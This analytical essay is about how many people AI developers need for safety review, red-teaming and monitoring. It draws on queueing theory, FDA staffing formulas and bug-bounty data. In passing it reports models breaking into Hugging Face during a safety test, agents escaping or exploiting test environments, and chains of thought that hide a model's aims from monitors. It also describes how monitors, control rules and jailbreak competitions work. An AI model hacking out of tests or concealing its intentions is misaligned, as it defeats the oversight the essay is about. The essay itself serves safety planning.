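Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, will already do harm during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted his post on X in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." If he is right, a staffing rule based on customer numbers would fail to account for some of the worst harms, because a model with no customers could cause them.

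*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2025) had made a related case a year earlier, calling AI companies' internal use of their own systems a key source of risk. Internal use can begin long before a model is announced. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had its model Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal use can also expose failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not captured, and paused access while it built new evaluations.

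The formula can count internal use like any other driver. If internal projects and runs in the example grow tenfold, the total rises to 58,000 hours and the team to 36 people, even with no new customers. This answers the objection about the number of staff, but it doesn't determine when they do their work. A developer could count every internal run and still schedule its tests for the weeks before public release, which would be too late for the harms Hobbhahn has in mind. OpenAI moved one check earlier for GPT-6 Astra, which had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use.

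Internal runs also differ too much in risk to count equally. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its model Sol use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring of any use with tools. A developer could likewise allow more staff hours for runs in which a capable model can execute code or reach the internet.

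Hobbhahn's claim goes too far if it means that external use no longer matters, because some harms, such as giving teenagers bad medical advice, can't happen during a training run.

### Why review teams need spare capacity

The formula gives a yearly total, but flags arrive unevenly. A team with just enough hours for the average workload will fall behind in busy periods and can't recover the hours it spent idle in quiet ones.

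Queueing theory, which telephone engineers developed to decide how many lines an exchange needed, starts from the offered load:

offered load = flags per hour × hours per flag

If 600 flags arrive an hour and each takes ten minutes to review, the load is 600 × 1/6 = 100, enough work to keep 100 reviewers constantly busy. If the developer has only 95, they clear 570 flags an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 5,040 after a week of round-the-clock work. A flag that arrives then waits almost nine hours, and one that arrives three weeks later waits about 35. The wait keeps growing for as long as the load exceeds the number of reviewers. Even 100 reviewers are too few in the standard model with random arrivals, because the backlog never settles at a stable level.

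The square-root staffing rule estimates how large the margin should be:

reviewers = load + β × √load

The multiplier β sets the quality of service. *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (Halfin and Whitt, 1981) provides the mathematics for queues whose arrivals and staff both grow very large. With a load of 100 and β = 1, the rule gives 110 reviewers, and the paper's limit formula gives about a 22% chance that a flag has to wait. The older Erlang C formula, which is exact for a given team size under the same assumptions, gives about 24%. Flags that do wait are delayed by only a minute on average. Doubling the margin from 10 reviewers to 20 cuts the chance of waiting to about 3%.

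Random fluctuations partly cancel out in a large flow, so the margin grows more slowly than the load. If the volume quadruples, the load rises to 400 and the margin, its square root, to 20, so the team needs 420 reviewers for about the same chance of waiting. That is 3.8 times as many reviewers for four times the work, so a larger team is only slightly more efficient. These figures are for reviewers on duty. To keep 110 on duty at all hours, a developer needs about 460 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave.

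Gopalakrishnan and Zhong (2023) name call centres as a classic use of such models. Flags resemble calls in some ways, but related flags arrive in clusters when a trick spreads among users, so a team needs a wider margin than the rule gives.

The margin protects against random variation but does little against growth. A 10% rise in flags brings the load to 110, which uses up the whole margin. Flags would rise that much in about two months if they grew as fast as ChatGPT's users, whose number is estimated to double every 14 months, or in 13 days if they grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue, which is estimated to double every 3.2 months. The team of 420 has a margin of only 5% and would outgrow it in about a month at the first rate or a week at the second. A developer therefore has to staff for the load it expects when new reviewers start work.

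### A 30-minute limit on alerts

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a deadline for reviewers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches training runs and evaluations and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

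Press accounts differ on whether the pause is automatic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as automatic. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the teams pause the run themselves, which matches OpenAI's own wording. The difference affects staffing because a manual pause requires someone to be awake and free to order it. The two 30-minute periods also run one after the other, so activity could continue for an hour after the monitors first detected it.

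For a large review team of the kind described above, 30 minutes is ample, since a flag that has to wait does so for about a minute. A small expert team's deadline is harder to meet because it covers the investigation as well as the wait. Suppose three serious alerts arrive each hour and an investigation takes 20 minutes on average, with the variation that the Erlang formula assumes. That is enough work to occupy one investigator full time. With two on duty, 33% of alerts are still open after 30 minutes. A third investigator reduces this to 24%, but no number of people can bring it below 22%, because that share of investigations takes longer than 30 minutes even without a wait. If better logs and tools halve the average investigation to ten minutes, two people leave only 6% of alerts open after 30 minutes. Once a team like this has two or three people on duty, faster investigation helps much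 more than further hiring.

OpenAI's rule gives managers a reason to hire, because a shortage of staff leads to more pauses and lost research time. In an ordinary review queue, a shortage instead leaves harmful activity running for longer. But the rule also gives tired reviewers a reason to declare an alert false at minute 29. OpenAI could check for this by having someone else re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts.

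Anthropic, by contrast, automates the first response. According to Nolan, it built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a human. The reviewer's speed matters less for safety in that design, provided the system recognises the attempt, because it neither blocks nor reports attempts it misses.

### What automation can save

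Automated graders can clear many flags before a person sees them. The number of reviewers who must be busy is then

load = flags per hour × share that needs a person × hours per flag

Suppose 6,000 flags arrive each hour and software settles 90% of them. People review the other 600 at ten minutes each, which is again a load of 100. If volume quadruples and the software still settles 90%, the load is 400. Automation makes the team a tenth of the size it would be without it, but the team still grows in proportion to use.

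For the load to stay at 100, the share that needs a person has to fall as fast as volume rises, from 10% to 2.5% when volume quadruples and to 0.3% after five doublings. Five doublings take almost six years at ChatGPT's rate but 16 months in the fast case, so the software would have to improve very quickly to keep up.

A developer can always reduce the share of flags that people review by letting software clear more of them, but the software may then miss more real problems. If 1 in 100 of the flags it clears is a real problem, it misses 54 an hour at the original volume. At four times the volume, with the same staff reviewing 600 flags an hour, it misses 234 an hour, more than four times as many.

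Whether that happens depends on how reliable the graders are. In OpenAI's monitoring of training runs, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and refer possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI's August post gives no error rates for the system. One known weakness is that a model's written chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real aims, according to research cited by Fortune, including work by Anthropic scientists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions. An investigator that relies on misleading reasoning could clear the most important cases.

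Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's mental-health answers often disagreed, so grading software that disagreed with one of them as often as they disagreed with each other might be no worse than a second clinician. To tell whether software is good enough to replace any of the human graders on questions like these, a developer needs several people to judge each sample case.

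Auditing a grader to learn its error rate takes a fixed amount of work. By the rule of three, if people recheck 3,000 randomly chosen flags that the grader cleared and find no real problems, the share of cleared flags that are real problems is probably below 1 in 1,000. At ten minutes per flag, the recheck takes 500 hours. The developer has to repeat the audit when it changes the grader or the model under review, so these hours count as work per release.

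Monitoring needs more computing power as use grows, even when staffing doesn't increase. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

### A staffing formula in use

Each year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a formula of this kind to adjust the total fees that drug companies pay towards the cost of reviewing their products to the work it expects. It used to base this adjustment largely on the average number of past submissions. Since fiscal year 2021 it has used a "capacity planning adjustment" for new drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), and it added generic drugs in 2024. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025), which the agency commissioned, describes the steps.

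1. Forecast the number of submissions of each type, such as applications for new drugs and requests for meetings.
2. Multiply each number by the average hours that one such submission took over the past three years. Add up the results, divide by 2,080 hours to get full-time posts, and allow for leave, training and administration. Subtract the staff available, including planned hires and expected departures.
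3. Have managers adjust the result for unfilled vacancies, spare funds and the number of people the agency can realistically hire.
4. Multiply the approved posts by the full cost of a post and add the sum to the fees.

Without the allowance for support work, the core of the calculation is

extra posts = (sum of forecast submissions × hours per submission) ÷ 2,080 − posts available

An AI developer could learn from how the agency tracks staff time. The agency knows its hours per submission because staff record their time all year, up from eight weeks a year before the reform. In fiscal 2024 the drug centre spent about twice as many hours on products still in clinical trials as on original applications for new drugs. A staffing plan based only on applications for approval, the closest equivalent to an AI release, would have left out the larger part of the work.

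The table covers the new-drug programme. A positive error means that the forecast of total review staff was too high.

| Fiscal year | Error in forecast staff | Extra posts from the formula | Extra posts after managers' adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +2.2% | 328 | 42 |
| 2022 | +9.6% | 235 | 85 |
| 2023 | −1.8% | 160 | 37 |
| 2024 | −4.7% | 114 | 72 |

These forecasts are good, but a small percentage error in the total workload can be a large error in the number of people to hire. At the drug centre, the review hours recorded in 2024 equal about 1,280 full-time posts. The forecast for that centre was 4% too low, or about 51 posts, while the shortage calculated with the formula that year was 70 posts.

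The forecasts were much worse for biosimilars. Eastern Research Group states in its summary that every year's staffing forecast came within 10% of the actual figure, but its detailed results show that the biosimilar forecasts were 18% too low in 2023 and 24% too low in 2024. It attributes these errors to small numbers and a short history. Growth may also have contributed, since total hours on biosimilars rose 82% between 2020 and 2024, compared with 16% for the drug centre's work on new drugs. In 2023 the forecast number of biosimilar submissions was only 2% off, so most of that year's error must have come from the work each submission took or from a shift towards more demanding types. A three-year average of past hours reacts slowly to such changes. AI developers face faster growth and a quicker shift towards complex agent work, so they should expect errors closer to those for biosimilars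 and update their estimates of hours per flag far more often than once a year.

Accurate forecasts did not lead to full staffing. Citeline's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs*, which covers the formula's first year, reported that the FDA funded few of the additional posts, partly because it had limited ability to hire and partly because the full number would have cost another $98.7 million in fees, or about $300,000 a post. By October 2022 the FDA had overruled the formula every time but once, according to Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing*. For biosimilars, managers cut the increase to zero every year from 2021 to 2024, although the forecasts of total staff were too low in at least two of those years.

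Among other limits, the drug centre's managers cap new posts at the largest net gain in staff the centre achieved in any of the previous five years. This keeps plans realistic for an agency that grows by a few per cent a year, but it would guarantee a staff shortage at a company whose workload doubles every year.

In 2021 the agency's actual review staffing was within about 2% of the forecast, although it had approved only 42 of the 328 extra posts. Existing staff may have taken time from other duties, or the formula may have underestimated the capacity available. The managers' cuts might suggest that the formula exaggerated the need, but the comparison can't settle this. Actual staffing appears to come from recorded hours, which leave out work that an understaffed office lacked the staff to do. A developer that checks its own forecasts should compare them with its backlog as well as its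 timesheets.

The agency has also struggled to fill planned posts. FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* cover a separate set of hiring goals for the new-drug programme. The agency had made 151 of 210 planned hires for fiscal year 2023 by the end of that year, 56 of 79 for 2024 by the end of 2024, and 17 of 44 for 2025 by the end of 2025. The drug and biologics centres had made 200 of their 209 hires for 2023 by December 2025, more than two years after that fiscal year ended.

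Much larger staff losses followed these gains. The drug centre's staff fell 18% during fiscal 2025, from 6,044 to 4,951, and the biologics centre's fell 16%, according to FDA's *CDER & CBER Net Hiring Data*. RAPS's *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* links the losses to the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. The agency has since said it is hiring more than 1,000 people, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*.

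FDA drug reviews slowed somewhat. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* cites an analysis by the investment bank RBC, which found that the agency completed 78% of approvals on time in the second half of 2025, down from the usual 85% to 90%. RBC's analysts blamed short-staffing, but an investor's analysis of half a year of data is weak evidence.

In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the drug centre lost 746 people and gained six, which more than erased its net gain of 562 over the two previous years. An AI company can reorganise at least as quickly as a government, so a commitment to safety staffing needs to cover how many people the company keeps in these roles as well as how many posts it opens.

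## How many red-teamers: what added effort finds

The staffing formula takes the hours for each release as given, so a developer still has to decide how many of those hours red-teaming needs. The rule of three doesn't help, because red-teamers don't sample at random. They look for new kinds of failure. Once they find one, engineers can work on it, and the fiftieth example is far less useful than the first. A red-team campaign is therefore big enough when more work would find little new.

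### Counting the types seen once

A developer can estimate how close it is to that point from its own list of findings. It sorts them into types and counts the types that have turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, is then

chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ all findings

Suppose a team has 400 findings, and 20 types have turned up exactly once. The chance that the next finding will be a new type is about 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. To see why, suppose we took each finding off the list in turn and treated it as the next to arrive. In 20 of the 400 cases, its type would not be among the remaining findings.

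The 5% is the chance that the next finding, not the next attempt, will be of a new type. If only one attempt in 50 produces a finding, a new type appears about once in 1,000 attempts. The estimate is also rough, since the 20 could easily have been 15 or 25 by chance.

To turn this estimate into a stopping rule, the developer needs to know how many hours of testing each finding takes. If a finding takes five hours and has an estimated 5% chance of being a new type, finding a new type currently takes an average of 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 hours. The developer decides in advance the most hours it is willing to spend per new type, say 500, and stops when the estimated chance falls to 5 ÷ 500, or 1%.

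Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and their formulas, which also use the number of types seen twice, can predict how much work remains. If 10 types have been seen twice, a standard formula estimates that at least 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20 types remain unfound. Reaching 1% would then take about 640 more findings, including about 16 new types. At five hours per finding, that is 3,200 hours, or nine red-teamers each testing 30 hours a week for twelve weeks.

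The team should count severe failures separately and put a higher value on finding them. If finding a new way to get help with a weapon is worth 5,000 hours of searching, the team should continue until the estimate for that category is 0.1%.

A team that has found no failures can still use the method by sorting all the behaviour it has seen, including harmless behaviour, into types. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate then gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error. A first failure would be a new type of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than seeing some new type, harmless or not.

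### What breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that findings are independent random draws from a fixed set of possibilities, and red-teaming breaks this assumption in several ways.

When engineers retrain a model, some types of failure disappear and others become possible, so the old tally no longer applies. A new tool also brings failures that nobody has had a chance to find, and the team needs a new tally for those. A new attacker can make the estimate wrong even if the model stays the same. The 1% is the chance that this team's next finding is a new type, and people with other skills or languages may find types that the team would never reach.

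Testers who repeat themselves make the estimate too low. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, noticed that some of the crowdworkers Anthropic had hired reused a template to complete more paid tasks. If 200 of the 400 findings in the example were near copies of others, the developer should divide by 200, and the chance of a new type would be 10% instead of 5%. The estimate comes out too high when testers avoid what they already know, because repeats then rarely reach the list. One participant in Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, recalled a manager telling red-teamers to use their imagination because engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online.

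How findings are sorted also matters, because with very narrow categories almost every finding is the only one of its type. People may also disagree about what counts as a finding. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the same attacks as successful or not, the raters' agreement scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

If the sorting is consistent, a high estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but a low one is a weaker reason to stop, since this team may only have run out of ideas for testing this version of the model.

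### Evidence from software security

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating software testing as the discovery of species. Böhme tested the idea by running a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly little bias and improved as the fuzzer ran longer, even though this fuzzer learns from its earlier inputs and so doesn't sample at random. That is encouraging for red-teaming, where people also learn as they go. But a fuzzer runs far more tests than people can, and human testers may be biased in other ways.

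Böhme also criticised Google for giving each of more than 50 projects about the same fuzzing time, even though some campaigns stop making progress within hours and others continue for days. A developer that divides its red-teamers equally among categories of harm risks the same waste. It would do better to move them towards categories where a large share of the findings are still of types seen only once.

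Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for each security flaw they report, provide evidence on how adding people affects the number of flaws found. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. The number of rewarded bugs rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. Individual researchers' finds, however, tapered off quickly. By the fitted curve, a researcher's tenth find within one programme was only about one-seventieth as common as a first find. Across all programmes it was about one-eleventh as common, which suggests that people who had run out of finds in one product could still find bugs in others. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement each other because each brings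 a different mix of skills and habits of thought.

This is only an association, because a programme with many flaws or generous rewards attracts more researchers and would have produced more bugs anyway. The pace of discovery fell after launch, and by the 32nd week it was about a quarter of its first-week level. Part of the decline came from researchers moving to newly launched programmes, where bugs were easier to find. A developer therefore can't assume that a bounty it opened last year still attracts much effort.

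### The size and yield of AI exercises

Anthropic's crowdworker study dates from 2022 and tested models far weaker than today's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's later bounty programme for filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public competition that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later Gray Swan competition.

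| Exercise | People | Effort | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 attacks | about 35% successful, by the attackers' own rating |
| Sharma and colleagues | about 183 active, of 405 invited | about 4,720 hours | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 successes |
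| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 | 272,000 attempts | 8,648 successes |

The number of people enrolled is a poor guide to effort. About 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to the bounty participated actively. Hours are a better measure but harder to estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent on the bounty from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. For the crowdworker study, the reported pace of at least ten conversations an hour implies at most about 3,900 hours.

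The number of successes can also overstate how much red-teamers found. Participants in the 2025 agent competition succeeded 62,000 times, in about 3.4% of attempts, and got all 22 models to show every kind of behaviour the organisers had targeted. There were only 44 scenarios, so most of these successes must have repeated a failure that someone had already shown, though the variety may help engineers build defences. Checking every success would also take more than 10,000 hours at ten minutes each. The organisers had AI systems judge the submissions first and kept human experts for appeals.

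Bounties can buy red-teaming hours cheaply. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties, or about $20 per estimated hour, while OpenAI paid its experts roughly $100 an hour for GPT-4. The price is low because most participants earn little or nothing for an unsuccessful search, so it may not stay low if targets become harder and people give up.

Later rounds show that a small number of findings can prove little. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older filters and two in 226,000 against a newer design. The newer design's rate per query was about half as high, but if the two systems had been equally vulnerable, chance would have produced a result at least this favourable to the newer one about a quarter of the time. A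 developer may therefore need a much larger campaign to learn whether a repair worked than to find the next problem.

### More hours or different people

Twice in Anthropic's work, other people found attacks that a large group of testers had missed. In 2022 its own staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were not among the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks. In a later bounty round, participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The experts also put in substantial effort and used automated tools, so expertise may not fully explain their success.

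Each person still needs enough time. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found for the older filters. The only one found for the newer design took 100 hours. Active participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, which might be enough for a target like the older filters but probably not for one that takes 100 hours. Five people who each stop after 20 hours can't replace one person who works for 100, unless they share what they learn.

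A developer can test which it needs. Suppose only 1% of the original team's findings in the example are now new types, so the team needs 500 hours to find one. The developer brings in a few people with other backgrounds and compares their first 40 findings with the existing list. If six are new types, the newcomers' rate is 15%. Even if they take 15 hours per finding, three times as long as the original team, they need only 100 hours to find a new type, and the developer should hire more people like them. If none of the 40 is a new type, the developer has better grounds for stopping.

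### What limits a team of a given size

For some harms, few people can tell whether an attack has worked. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the chemistry or weapons knowledge to judge certain answers, and hiring another 300 from the same source would not have solved that. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that company employees may also lack linguistic, cultural, legal or historical training, and that their employers don't reward it. Developers bring in outside experts instead, sometimes compensating them with model access or prestige. Experts who work on those terms may be hard to bring back at short notice when usage or the product changes.

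Strain from disturbing material reduces the hours each tester can work. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and found that most companies offered no formal psychological support. One participant said her company moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men had complained or left, partly because managers thought women were less likely to quit. Anthropic's 2022 reviewers reported mostly positive feelings, but they could preview and skip upsetting conversations, and the survey was optional, so the worst affected may not have answered. Lowering the weekly limit on disturbing material from 30 hours per tester to 20 raises the number of people needed for the 3,200-hour campaign from nine to 13 or 14.

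Automation had relieved little of this pressure. Of 15 red-teamers asked, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, mainly because they found the tools inaccurate or unsuited to the work. The tools have probably improved since the interviews, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025.

The way an organisation runs its red team can waste the team's capacity. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when repairs are expensive and a serious finding can delay the launch. Some had little freedom to choose what to look for. One was given a government list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them, a method that can't reveal types of harm the list leaves out. Red teams were also often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers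 defending the system.

Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee independence. The two participants who described the most direct pressure from their bosses both worked as outsourced red-teamers. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win. The other's team had found a way to interrupt a weather-prediction system, and the team's leaders ordered it to stop the attacks. Seventeen interviews can't show how common such pressure is, and the sample included university researchers as well as company testers.

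This kind of pressure also distorts the discovery curve, because when testers hold back findings, the team appears to be running out of new types to find. A developer can reduce the risk by committing to a stopping rule before the campaign starts and having the red team report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

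## Fixed shares of staff, compute and money

A developer can promise that a fixed percentage of its staff, computing power or budget will always go to safety. This is much simpler than basing the amount of testing on workload and red-team findings, which requires forecasts, time records and a good deal of judgement, very little of which outsiders can check.

A promise to assign 10% of staff to safety work is easy to understand, and an auditor with the payroll and a definition of safety work can check it. The safety team grows with the company, and nobody has to forecast flags or releases. A share is also harder to cut than an estimate. The FDA's managers could defend their cuts to the formula's estimates as a judgement about what was realistic, but a manager who promised 10% and delivered 4% could not use that defence.

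### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (*Science*, May 2024; earlier version autumn 2023), calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It argues that companies spend vast resources on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe, and cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The paper argues that safety problems need their own research because training bigger models won't solve them. Many of these problems have been studied so little, it says, that more work may well lead to progress. It also argues that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early.

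Bengio and colleagues justify the one-third figure by the stakes and by calling it comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but they don't estimate how much work the problems require. Their reasons are good ones for spending more, but would support a quarter or a half about as well.

The proposal is also mostly about research, in areas such as interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), defences against AI-enabled attacks, and better ways to evaluate models. It doesn't list reviewing flags from live use. A developer with a research budget of $3 billion would have to spend $1 billion. Even at $1 million a person, the team of 25 in the staffing example would cost $25 million, a fortieth of that sum, excluding computing costs. The developer could therefore clear every flag and still fall far short of the required third. It could also spend the full third while its review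 backlog kept growing.

### How large the shares are now

No developer has given outsiders a reliable figure for the share of its staff who work on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, relied on an outside count because the laboratories declined to provide staff numbers. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. According to the version of the column in Mint, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

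The count could be too high because Glass.ai included security work, people on temporary safety fellowships and bug bounty participants, who may not be employees. It could also be too low because Glass.ai could find only people whose work was visible online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but declined to give a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the real number.

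Anthropic's objection is plausible, since an engineer who spends two days a week on safety filters may have a job title that doesn't mention safety. But the count would have to be very wrong to change the overall picture. If Glass.ai missed half the safety staff, the true share is still below 7%. For the share to be a third, it must have missed nine out of ten. (The comparison with the proposed third is loose in any case, because that is a share of research money and not of employees.)

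The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July, also obtained few staffing numbers. Its survey asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work instead. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

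Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. These trends are weak evidence about effort, because a blog post and a paper can represent very different amounts of work, and Anthropic may have begun to write more about its products. They are even weaker evidence about testing capacity, since people who review flags rarely publish.

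### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI made the industry's best-documented commitment of a fixed share, but reportedly never delivered it. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

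OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team still published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

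OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and his sources were anonymous. Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which confirms a shortage but not its size. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had been there from the start.

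According to the sources, after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its allocation. A fixed share should make such influence unnecessary, but at OpenAI it didn't, partly because of how the promise was worded.

One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table works out all three with invented numbers, assuming OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year.

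| Compute for the team | Share of capacity, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Even on the most generous reading, the share ends at 2.5%, because "secured to date" limited the promise to compute OpenAI had in July 2023. On the least generous reading, the company could have given the team 2% in the only year the team existed and claimed to be on schedule.

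### What a share has to specify

The total from which the developer calculates the percentage has to keep growing with the company. It also affects whom the developer hires. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that in March 2026 sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's, while research made up 12% and 7%. Postings aren't hires, but if the companies fill these jobs in roughly those proportions, a fixed share of all staff will grow mainly with the sales force, and a share of research staff will grow much more slowly. Percentages of staff are also hard to compare between companies. Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind could report a higher safety share than a rival with an equally large safety team because its salespeople are on another payroll.

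The period over which a developer must meet a fixed share should be short. If spending is averaged over four years, the developer can put off most of it until the staff who made the promise have left. A quarterly minimum, with no credit for spending planned later, would have exposed the shortfall at OpenAI within months.

The hardest part to define is which work counts. OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute" to superalignment, so it could have counted compute used by teams other than the new one. It also described this work as additional to its efforts to make ChatGPT and other current models safer, so it could have kept the promise in full without running any extra tests on products in use.

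How much new work a fixed-share pledge requires depends on whether monitoring counts toward it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% extra compute, so a developer that monitored everything its models did would use about 17% of the combined total for monitoring. If monitoring counts, that developer has nearly met a 20% pledge before it runs any evaluation or red-team exercise.

If a developer commits a share of its staff to safety, the easiest way to raise the number of safety employees is to change job descriptions. Classifying staff honestly is also difficult, because Anthropic spreads safety work across teams, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader in 2026. Counting hours, as the FDA does, would help.

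Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to verify the figure, and the company has to face consequences for missing it. Companies can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits.

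A more precise pledge, with invented numbers, might read: "Each quarter, at least 5% of the chip-hours we use, including those that serve customers, will go to evaluation, red-teaming and reviewing findings. Monitoring does not count. An outside auditor will publish the percentage within 60 days. If we fall short, we will not start a new training run until we have made up the difference."

### Adequate resources under the EU code

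The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a standard without specifying a percentage. According to CSET, the European Commission released it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

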